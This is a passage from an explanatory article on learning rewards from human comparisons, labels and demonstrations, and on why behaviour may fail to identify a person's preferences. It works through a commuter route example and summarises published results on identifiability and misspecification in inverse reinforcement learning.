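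On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than simulated ones based on the true reward, apparently because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. On the other tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient.

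Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, for which people made 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the program did better than the same algorithm trained on the true reward, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level. The researchers suspect the short clips were confusing.

People took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and five hours in total per task. They judged less than 1% of the program's experience. The results with human answers come from a single run per task, so small differences from the other methods could be due to chance.

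The researchers also trained behaviours for which no reward existed. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which were made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned to keep pace with traffic. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

### Labels for single trajectories

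A reviewer might instead watch one drive at a time and label it good, neutral or unsafe. This lets the reviewer record that every available drive is unsafe, which a comparison can't show because it only identifies the better of two drives.

A simple model treats the three labels as bands on a single scale. The reviewer calls a drive "good" if its return seems above an upper cutoff and "unsafe" if it seems below a lower one. Suppose the cutoffs are −2 and −4, and the reviewer's impression of the return is as noisy as in the comparisons. The probability that the reviewer labels Route A "good" is then 1 / (1 + exp(0.4)), or 0.40. The probability of "unsafe" is 0.17, which leaves 0.43 for "neutral". The program can learn the cutoffs along with the reward.

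A single scale works badly if a drive can be excellent in most ways and still unsafe. The 12-minute route through the ambulance bay has a return of −1.4 for its time and turns, so the same model would call it good with probability 0.65 and unsafe with probability 0.07. A more flexible classifier learns a separate score z for each label and calculates

P(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all three labels. This classifier can learn that ambulance bays are unsafe without changing how it scores speed. But somebody still has to decide how to turn three scores into one reward. The log-odds of "good" against "unsafe" are z_good − z_unsafe, which leaves out the neutral score altogether.

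The proportions of the labels also affect the classifier's output. If a dataset has 19 good drives for every unsafe one, training on it raises the log-odds of "good" for every drive by log 19, or about 2.9, compared with training on a balanced dataset. This doesn't change the ranking of plans, but it could stop an alarm from going off if engineers chose its threshold using balanced data.

Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores, especially for robot movement. To test whether scores are also harder for a program to learn from, they trained reward models on the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where rewards varied widely in size, but neither kind of data was consistently better on the Atari games. Since these scores came from the simulator, the test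 doesn't measure the effect of inconsistent human scoring.

Labeling is simplest when the only question is whether a task is finished. Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of lecture slides, describes training a classifier on examples of success and failure and using its output as the reward. To stop the policy from finding states that fool the classifier, the method adds every state the policy visits to the failure examples. Some of those states are successes, so the classifier is given some wrong labels, which could harm its training.

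A classifier can still learn to recognize success when some of the supposed failures it trains on are actually successes. Suppose each training batch has equal numbers of success examples and supposed failures, and a fraction q of the supposed failures are successes that look just like the examples. The optimal classifier's output for a successful state is then 1 / (1 + q). If the supposed failures come from a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, this output is 0.83, and it never falls below 0.5 at any success rate. This doesn't hold if the policy succeeds in a way that the examples don't cover.

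The slides report a 2023 robot experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who used the final states of 50 demonstrations as success examples. Directly imitating the demonstrations succeeded 26% of the time, and reinforcement learning with the classifier succeeded 62%. Part of that gain may come from reinforcement learning's extra practice.

### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

A program that learns only from comparisons can get stuck if its policy never produces behavior that a person would prefer. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so clips from early in training all look equally bad. Demonstrations can show the program where to go, and it can then learn from comparisons to outperform the demonstrator.

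In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first train a policy to imitate demonstrations. A person then compares clips of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model learns from these comparisons. Training alternates between improving the policy and collecting more comparisons, while the demonstrations remain in the policy's training data. In some runs, the program also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips from the demonstrations with clips from the initial policy and labelling the demonstrations as better. This relies on the same assumption as Ho and Ermon's discriminator. The assumption is safest early in training, before the policy can outperform the demonstrator.

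The tests covered nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons each. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation on seven of the nine. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Q*bert, the program did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. Without demonstrations, it made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Most of these runs used simulated answers based on the game score, so the saving in human time mainly reflects fewer comparisons. When real people gave the answers, performance was usually similar but clearly worse in three games.

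Demonstrations helped less when they were poor. The expert was not very good at Enduro, and the demonstrations made the program worse at that game. In Breakout, the best strategy is to send the ball behind the wall of bricks, which the demonstrator never did. Automatically marking those demonstrations as better than the program's own play lowered its score.

Each trial on a robot is slow and expensive, so *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduces DemPref, a method that needs far fewer human comparisons. DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. It first uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to turn demonstrations into a probability distribution over the weights. It then narrows that distribution with comparisons, choosing each question so that either answer would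 rule out as much of the distribution as possible.

The driver's routes can show how this works. Suppose the program is deciding between the turn-averse reward and the time-only reward from earlier. After one trip on route A, the turn-averse reward has a probability of 0.57. The program could now ask the driver to compare any two routes:

| Question | Chance of choosing the first route, turn-averse driver | Chance of choosing the first route, time-only driver | Expected share removed by the less useful answer |
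|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| B or C? | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| A or C? | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

DemPref would ask about A and B. If the driver picks A, the probability of the turn-averse reward rises to 0.67. Asking about A and C would be nearly useless, because both kinds of driver usually prefer A.

A real robot has too many possible trajectories to list, and the search for a good question can end with two trajectories whose comparison gives the program little information. In the full version of DemPref, the person therefore ranks the new trajectories together with the demonstration or the best trajectory so far, which guarantees at least one sensible option.

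In simulations, DemPref learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as a method without demonstrations learned from 30 questions for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. With the arm, which is hard to control, three demonstrations gave worse results than one.

Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and they preferred to use it in future. They did not find it significantly easier to use, and some complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question. When trained only on demonstrations, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases, the program had put too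 much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the robot in one of the tests than it had been in training.

### Required and desired behaviour

In that failure, a strong preference for keeping clear of the obstacle outweighed the purpose of the task. This can happen whenever one reward function combines a robot's task requirements with a person's preferences. In the driver's case, a penalty of 1.1 for entering the ambulance bay is enough to make route A better than the 12-minute shortcut. But if the only other route took an hour and had two hard turns, that route's return would be −6.4, and the penalty would have to be more than 5. Removing the bay from the planner's map avoids the need to find the right penalty.

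*Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) separates required goals from preferences. The robot receives its required goals in a planning language, as conditions that the final state must satisfy. Preferences are soft constraints, which the person would like a plan to satisfy but will give up if they are too hard to satisfy or conflict with something else. For example, a robot setting a table must put every object in its place, but whether it closes the cupboards along the way is a preference.

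Narcomey and colleagues' program learns only the soft constraints. It shows the user ten pairs of trajectories, all of which complete the task, and a neural network predicts three preferences from the answers: whether to leave cupboards and drawers open or closed, how many of them to operate, and in what order to do the parts of the task. An answer often has several possible explanations. If the user picks a trajectory in which the robot closes the cupboards and serves the snacks first, the reason could be either feature or both. The researchers therefore also trained networks to predict a probability for each possible preference.

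The researchers compared the networks with a simple method that picks at random among all the preferences consistent with the user's answers. When simulated users made no mistakes, the simple method identified all three preferences 90% of the time and the best network 72%. With a little noise, the network did better, identifying them 65% of the time compared with 53% for the simple method. At β = 1, which the researchers call a typical level of noise, the best network was right only 22% of the time and the simple method 7%. The researchers supplied the required goals and gave all three preferences equal importance, so the program never had to learn which conditions a person would refuse to give up.

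## Does behaviour determine the preference behind it, if the person acts as assumed?

Even with exactly the right human model and unlimited recorded trips, a program may be unable to work out a person's reward, because different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Identifiability is the question of whether the data, however plentiful, would single out one reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a unique answer is often unnecessary. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same plan, a planner can use any of them.

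### One choice, two scenes

If a perfectly rational driver takes route A to work, we can infer only that the most extra time they would accept to avoid a hard turn is between 1 and 10 minutes. This is enough to plan the trip to work, since A is the best route under every reward in that range.

Now suppose the driver has to get to the airport and has two new routes. Route D (a new one, replacing the 18-minute route D used earlier) takes 20 minutes and has 2 hard turns, while route E takes 14 minutes and has 4. The table adds up the total cost of each route in minutes for two possible drivers:

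| Cost of a hard turn | A | B | C | Choice to work | D | E | Choice to airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 24 | 28 | 32 | A | 24 | 22 | E |
| 4 minutes | 28 | 40 | 34 | A | 28 | 30 | D |

Both drivers always take A to work, so a program couldn't learn which of them prefers E from any number of those trips. Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule gives an estimate of 2.8 minutes per turn, so a program using it would recommend E to both drivers, which is wrong for the second. Observing the airport trip would narrow the range. D and E are equally good for a driver who would accept 3 extra minutes to avoid a turn, so choosing E puts that figure between 1 and 3 minutes, and choosing D puts it between 3 and 10.

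These amounts are in minutes because a perfectly rational driver's choices never reveal the absolute size of the penalties. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best route stays the best. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore lead to the same choices as penalties of 10 and 20.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious change that leaves the best policy the same. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward with

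R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts it. The same cancellation happens between every bracket and the next, which leaves only γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, the return of every trajectory that starts at s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀). The differences between these returns stay the same, and so do the Boltzmann probabilities.

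Suppose route A crosses a bridge halfway, with 10 minutes and one hard turn on either side. Each half then has a reward of −1.2. If we give the bridge a potential of 5 and everywhere else a potential of zero, with no discounting, the first half's reward becomes 3.8 and the second half's becomes −6.2, but the total is still −2.4. Someone who looked at each reward separately would conclude that the driver loves getting to the bridge and hates leaving it. In the simplest version of this problem, given in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025), a person who moves from one place to another may like the second place or dislike the first.

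### What choice frequencies add

A Boltzmann-rational driver sometimes takes the worse routes, and how often this happens is informative. Under the Boltzmann formula, the logarithm of the ratio between two routes' probabilities equals β times the difference between their returns. With a penalty of m per minute and h per hard turn, and β = 1,

log(P(A) / P(B)) = 4h − 4m,

log(P(A) / P(C)) = 10m − h.

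After a very large number of trips, the frequencies of A, B and C would match their probabilities, which are 0.472, 0.316 and 0.212. The two logarithms are then 0.4 and 0.8, and solving the equations gives m = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the driver's true penalties. Finding their absolute size requires knowing β. If β were 2, the same frequencies would give m = 0.05 and h = 0.1, though a turn would still be as bad as two extra minutes.

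The result also depends on the form of the noise. A driver might take the best route 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time by mistake. These frequencies would be the same whether the driver dislikes a turn as much as 2 extra minutes of driving or 9. A program that assumes the Boltzmann formula would conclude that B and C have equal returns, which is true only if the driver dislikes a turn as much as 2.8 extra minutes. It would be confidently wrong about most such drivers, and more data would increase its confidence. Skalse and colleagues explain that Boltzmann noise reveals how much better one option is than another, but many other kinds of noise do not.

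The program's task was also easier because it considered only two features. No combination of m and h amounts to a bonus for reaching the bridge, so the program never had to distinguish the original reward from the shaped one.

### What unlimited data leave open

Without a restriction to a few features, more rewards fit. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward would go unnoticed with unlimited data, assuming a known β wherever there is Boltzmann noise:

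| Data | Changes the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions of a perfectly rational person | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational person | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to steps nobody can reach |
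| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Changes to impossible steps |

Comparisons without noise are less informative than noisy ones because they show only the order of the trajectories. If a driver prefers a 15-minute trip to a 20-minute one, and a 20-minute trip to a 40-minute one, we still don't know whether the driver would give up a reliable 20-minute road for one that usually takes 15 minutes but occasionally 40.

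Data is never unlimited in practice, so no realistic log could distinguish a penalty of 10 for driving through the ambulance bay from a penalty of 20. A Boltzmann-rational driver occasionally takes every route, including the 12-minute shortcut through the bay, but would take that shortcut only about once in 17,000 trips if the penalty were 10, and about once in 380 million if it were 20.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits the behaviour of a maximum-entropy decision-maker. With β = 1, it is

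r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′),

where π is the observed policy and v can be any function of the state. Whichever v we choose, it turns out to be the value function for the resulting reward. The policy therefore gives no direct information about how valuable each state is. In a city with 1,000 junctions and three possible turns at each, the reward consists of 3,000 numbers. The turning probabilities at a junction must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,000 free.

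The behaviour can still determine which whole trajectories a person prefers. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this weak identifiability and prove that it holds for maximum-entropy behaviour when the outcome of each action is certain and everyone starts in the same state. Strong identifiability means that the data determine the reward of each step, up to one constant added to all of them. It requires enough variety in the possible trajectories. For example, if every route that uses the first half of A also uses the second half, we can't tell from people's choices of route how the penalty is divided between the two halves.

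Even weak identifiability can fail when outcomes are random. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the next state is completely random whatever the person does. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but the person can't make reaching it more likely and acts at random. Someone with no preference between the states would behave the same way.

### When the environment changes

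Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, in that case, every reward consistent with a maximum-entropy policy gives the same differences in value between any two policies. It therefore recommends recovering the exact reward only when somebody wants to interpret it or use it under different conditions.

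A small example shows what can go wrong. A driver leaves home by turning left to the ring road or right to the high street. Either turn has a reward of −1, and the rest of the trip has a reward of −1 on the ring road and −3 on the high street. The returns are therefore −2 and −4, and with β = 1 the driver turns left 88% of the time. Suppose a program stops after the first step of the classification method and uses the logarithms of the turning probabilities as its reward. These are −0.13 for left and −2.13 for right. The rest of the trip gets zero because there is only one way to go, which the driver takes with probability 1.

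Then roadworks divert the traffic, so that turning left leads to the high street and turning right to the ring road. The driver now turns left only 12% of the time, but the program still predicts 88%, because its reward for turning left included the benefit of reaching the ring road. Ng and colleagues' shaping formula avoids this problem because it attaches the potential to the state the driver reaches. It would still go wrong if the discount factor changed.

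Another weakness of rewards that depend on an action's outcome is that two different rewards can predict the same choices until the outcome probabilities change. Suppose a drawbridge is up 10% of the time, and crossing has a reward of −1 when it is down and −11 when it is up and the driver has to wait. The average is −2. A reward of −3 when the bridge is down and +7 when it is up has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. If the bridge is later up half the time, the true average falls to −6, while the second reward's average rises to +2. If the program had learned the second reward, it would then send the driver to the bridge because that reward is higher when the driver has to wait.

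Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Wherever the chances of different outcomes change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give actions any average reward. This holds only if the reward can depend on the outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the drawbridge problem disappears, but the diverted-traffic problem remains.

### Learning from several environments

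The diversion also provides the missing information. Let a be how much the driver prefers turning left to turning right, ignoring where the turns lead, and b how much the driver prefers the ring road to the high street. Before the roadworks, the log-odds of turning left are a + b = 2. Afterwards they are a − b = −2. The only solution is a = 0 and b = 2, so the driver doesn't mind which way to turn and prefers the ring road.

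Cao and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour in two environments is generally enough to determine their reward, up to an added constant. The reward must be the same in both environments, and the environments must differ enough in their discount factors or in the effects of actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the case where the observations come from two people with the same reward.

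In practice, environments that barely differ help little. If the roadworks diverted only one car in 20 onto the other road, the second equation would be a + 0.9b = 1.8. An error of 0.1 in measuring those log-odds would then change the estimate of b by 1, compared with 0.05 with the full diversion.

A program that can choose the environments learns faster. It could offer the perfectly rational driver two routes that are equally good if avoiding a turn is worth 5.5 minutes to the driver. The driver's choice would halve the range of 1 to 10 minutes, and seven such choices would narrow it to less than a tenth of a minute. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a similar result for whole reward functions. If a program can observe a person in any environment it chooses, it can identify a reward over d states to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε)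 environments.

Building a new environment for every question is impractical, so in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the program choose environments from a fixed list. In a driving simulator, the list might contain different road conditions. The person's choices in each environment depend on only some parts of the reward. For example, if every route in a town has two hard turns, no number of trips there would reveal the turn penalty.

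The method first collects demonstrations in each environment on a list, in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide where to collect more. It then repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would reveal the most about the uncertain parts of the reward. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst environment on the list is roughly proportional to 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. In environments outside the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations the method collects.

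In Villin and colleagues' experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. This matters when each demonstration requires a skilled operator. The guarantees assume a known β and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

### Feasible reward sets

A program can keep all the rewards that fit the behaviour, called the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. For the perfectly rational driver on the way to work, this set contains every reward with a hard-turn penalty between 1 and 10 minutes.

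Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this idea to people who make mistakes. They need an upper limit on how much worse each person's behaviour is than the best possible, but they don't assume a formula for the noise. Each person's behaviour then rules out some rewards, and the program keeps the ones that remain.

Suppose one person takes route A, which is at most 2 minutes worse than optimal when each hard turn counts as some number of extra minutes. That number must then be between 0.5 and 12. A second person with the same preferences takes route B, which is at most 4 minutes worse than optimal. If a hard turn counted as more than 2 minutes, B would be more than 4 minutes worse than A, so the worse driver's choice narrows the range considerably, to between 0.5 and 2. However, if we had wrongly set the second limit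 at 3 minutes, the range would end at 1.75 and exclude the true value of 2.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set, and work out exactly when a new person shrinks it. They also show that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if nobody in the data is nearly optimal. This requires the imperfect demonstrators' behaviour to rule out every reward under which the optimal behaviour would be clearly bad.

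A constant reward always stays in the set, just as the zero reward always satisfies Ng and Russell's condition. A program that has to act on a single reward therefore needs another rule for choosing one. The analysis also covers only one environment, so it doesn't show that the remaining rewards would agree after a change like the diversion.

### Unknown beliefs

Knowing someone's reward is not always enough to predict what they will do, because their choices also depend on what they believe. Suppose the driver who counts each turn as 2 extra minutes thinks roadworks have raised the time for route E from 14 minutes to 17. Including turns, the driver counts E as 25 minutes and D as 24, and so takes D. An observer who assumed that the driver expected E to take 14 minutes would wrongly conclude that the driver counts each turn as at least 3 extra minutes.

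*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this problem can persist even when the agent's beliefs about its usual environment are perfectly accurate. The paper studies AI systems, but its mathematics applies to anything that behaves as if it chose the best action according to a causal model of the world. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, including how good each result is for the agent, but not the agent's causal model.

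In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models agree on all the original data but make different predictions for these new patients. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of them and the second for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. Observers can't tell which model the AI uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

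The original data still imply that the AI believes the second treatment's success rate is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than the first's. If the whole range were above zero, an observer could rule out the first treatment as the AI's choice. Bellot and colleagues derive a test for when an observer can rule out at least one decision in this way. The test is more likely to succeed if the condition imposed by the change, here the fixed level of blood pressure, was already common in the original data.

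## What happens when people do not act as the model assumes?

Suppose the driver wrongly believes that a bridge on route B is closed. Over 100 mornings, the driver takes A 68 times and C 31 times, which is roughly how a Boltzmann-rational person would choose if B did not exist. On the remaining morning, the driver forgets about the bridge and takes B.

A program that knows the bridge is open, and assumes the driver knows too, has to explain why the driver almost never takes the fastest route. With β = 1, the penalties m per minute and h per hard turn must satisfy

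log(68 / 1) = 4h − 4m,

log(68 / 31) = 10m − h.

The solution is m ≈ 0.20 and h ≈ 1.26, so the program estimates that the driver considers a hard turn as bad as about six extra minutes, when the true figure is two.

This reward reproduces the driver's choices on the 100 mornings exactly, so testing its predictions on more trips to work would not expose the mistake. The mistake shows up on the way to the airport, where neither of the two routes, D and E, goes near the bridge. The program would recommend route D, although the driver is better off on route E, which is six minutes faster but has two more hard turns.

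A model is misspecified when the way it assumes people act doesn't match how they really act. More data doesn't help, because the program assigns steadily more probability to the wrong preferences.

### Actions, information and plans

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe three things a program can get wrong about a person: the actions they can take, the information they have and their long-term plans.

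A program can infer the wrong preferences if it is wrong about what a person knows or believes. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew this would infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe that it works, they may have picked up the wrong pill, or they may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If a person knows more than the program assumes, a sensible plan can also look irrational.

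Mistakes about actions have similar effects. If a program treats an action as available to a person when it isn't, it may infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it. A height limit on route B that kept out the driver's van would cause the same kind of error as the bridge. A program that learns from video also has to identify what the person did. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when somebody attacks him. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on mental processes that video doesn't record, so software that labels it a deliberate action is only assuming that it was one.

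Some errors come from how people weigh the future. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, since finishing early is slightly better and waiting gains nothing. But Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter, who divides the weight of anything t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 1, doing the work tomorrow seems half as bad as doing it today, while a day's delay makes little difference to a distant reward. So each day before the last, she plans to do the task the next day.

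Two programs inferred Alice's preferences from her choices. The first assumed that she was rational apart from some random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, it attributed all her choices to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. The second program also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

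Long-term plans are hard to infer because most of the evidence is about the steps, not the goal. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about the steps could easily do worse. Online records make this harder because they may show a student reading course notes most evenings but not the exam or the internship that followed.

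A program with the right goal might not predict details, such as which chapter the student reads next, better than one with the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans take seriously the objection that it would, but they point to language modelling, where simple models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted the next word better than models built on it.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

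How wrong can a human model be before the inferred reward is wrong too? Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up a general way to answer this. Let f be the human model that the program assumes and g the process that really produces the behaviour. Both turn a reward into a policy. If the true reward is R, the program observes the policy g(R) and, given unlimited data, finds a reward R′ that satisfies

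f(R′) = g(R).

The assumed model tolerates the error if R′ is always close enough to R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The looser one requires R′ and R to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole order correct |
|---|---|---|
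| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann-rational model in the table applies the formula separately at each junction and scores each turn as if the person would drive perfectly afterwards. It tolerates large departures from its assumptions. In the previous section, a driver took the best route 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, and a program that assumed Boltzmann noise misjudged the penalty the driver places on a hard turn. The program would still identify A as the best route to work. But this guarantee covers only the environment where the program observed the driver, so it could recommend the wrong route to the airport.

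The maximum-entropy model tolerates less because it doesn't always predict that the best action will be the most common. Suppose turning left leads to one road with a return of −2, and turning right leads to a choice of two roads, each with a return of −2.3. With β = 1, the model predicts that the driver turns right 60% of the time, because that turn offers two roads instead of one.

Many kinds of random slip meet the condition for the Boltzmann model, but some systematic mistakes do not. Alice waits on eight days out of nine, although working would be better for her. A driver may mind turns so little that B is the best route, but mostly take A because they mistakenly think B's bridge is closed. In both cases the most common action isn't the best one, and the program may get even the best policy wrong.

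### Small errors in discounting and dynamics

A human model also needs a discount factor and a description of how actions lead to outcomes. Published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so a program's discount factor is often little more than a guess. Skalse and Abate showed that none of the three standard models can guarantee the best policies if the assumed discount factor or outcome probabilities differ at all from the true ones. They expected that a small error would still lead to a similar policy.

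In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if its discount factor or outcome probabilities are even slightly wrong.

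A program that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward because of potential-based shaping, which moves reward between steps without affecting behaviour. Suppose a driver can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way, and we alter the reward function by adding 990 for driving to the café and subtracting 1,000 for driving on from it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the changes cancel out, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.98, they make stopping at the café better by 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10. If the driver's discount factor is 0.99 and the program assumes 0.98, the original and altered rewards produce identical behaviour, but the program can rank the routes differently under each. Because the behaviour is identical, the program infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward can't be close to both the original and the altered one.

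Wrong assumptions about outcome probabilities cause similar trouble. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone moving on a slippery grid, where a step to the right ends straight ahead, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward might give +1 for each outcome, while another gives −1 for going straight and +2 for each diagonal, which has the same average. If the program wrongly assumes that the grid isn't slippery, only the straight step matters, so the first reward encourages moving right and the second discourages it.

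Skalse and Abate also find that a slight error in the observed policy can be enough to infer the wrong preferences, even if the human model is otherwise correct. Someone who very slightly dislikes turns and someone who likes them equally slightly both choose almost at random, although they want opposite things. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't solve this, because adding a lot of shaping makes a reward bigger without changing the behaviour.

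These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. The café example needed an implausible bonus of 990 followed by a penalty of 1,000. With a bonus of 0.99 and a penalty of 1, the error would be only 0.01. A program limited to penalties for minutes and turns could never learn such a reward. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can help, as long as the true one is still among them. But the restriction does not prevent errors like the one in the bridge example, where the program used the right two features and still reached the wrong conclusion.

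### When rationality itself is unknown

So far, the program has assumed a specific human model that was wrong in some respect. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that a program that assumes nothing about how rational the person is can't infer this along with the reward unless it makes further assumptions.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For a driver who always takes route A, at least three pairs fit:

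| Planner | Penalty or bonus per minute | Penalty or bonus per hard turn | Returns of A, B and C | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best route | −0.1 | −0.2 | −2.4, −2.8, −3.2 | A |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst route | +0.1 | +0.2 | 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 | A |
| Indifferent: takes A whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | A |

Under the anti-rational explanation, the app would infer that the driver prefers long, twisting journeys but keeps failing to find them. It would recommend C, or a far worse route if it could search the whole map.

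Every possible reward fits every possible policy, because the indifferent planner works with any reward. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with an earlier result about unknown rewards. The regret of a policy is the best achievable return minus the return that the policy gets. They show that for any policy a program follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

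No set of environments can distinguish a rational driver from an anti-rational driver with the opposite reward, because the two behave identically on every map. In the previous section, by contrast, watching the driver before and after a traffic diversion resolved an ambiguity that a single environment could not.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

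We can reproduce the behaviour from any pair that fits it by applying the planner to the reward, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent pair is very close to being as simple as possible, since it consists of the behaviour and a zero. So is a pair in which the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward. Occam's razor favours these explanations, even though we learn nothing useful from them about what the person wants.

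Preferring simpler explanations also fails to rule out the anti-rational pair. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behavior, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, and the new pair fits equally well. This adds only two minus signs, so the two pairs are almost equally complex.

A realistic description of a person is probably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify where the person makes mistakes and how large they are. Mindermann and Armstrong mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include many such details. Mindermann and Armstrong also note that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person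 over time, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine what counts as rational.

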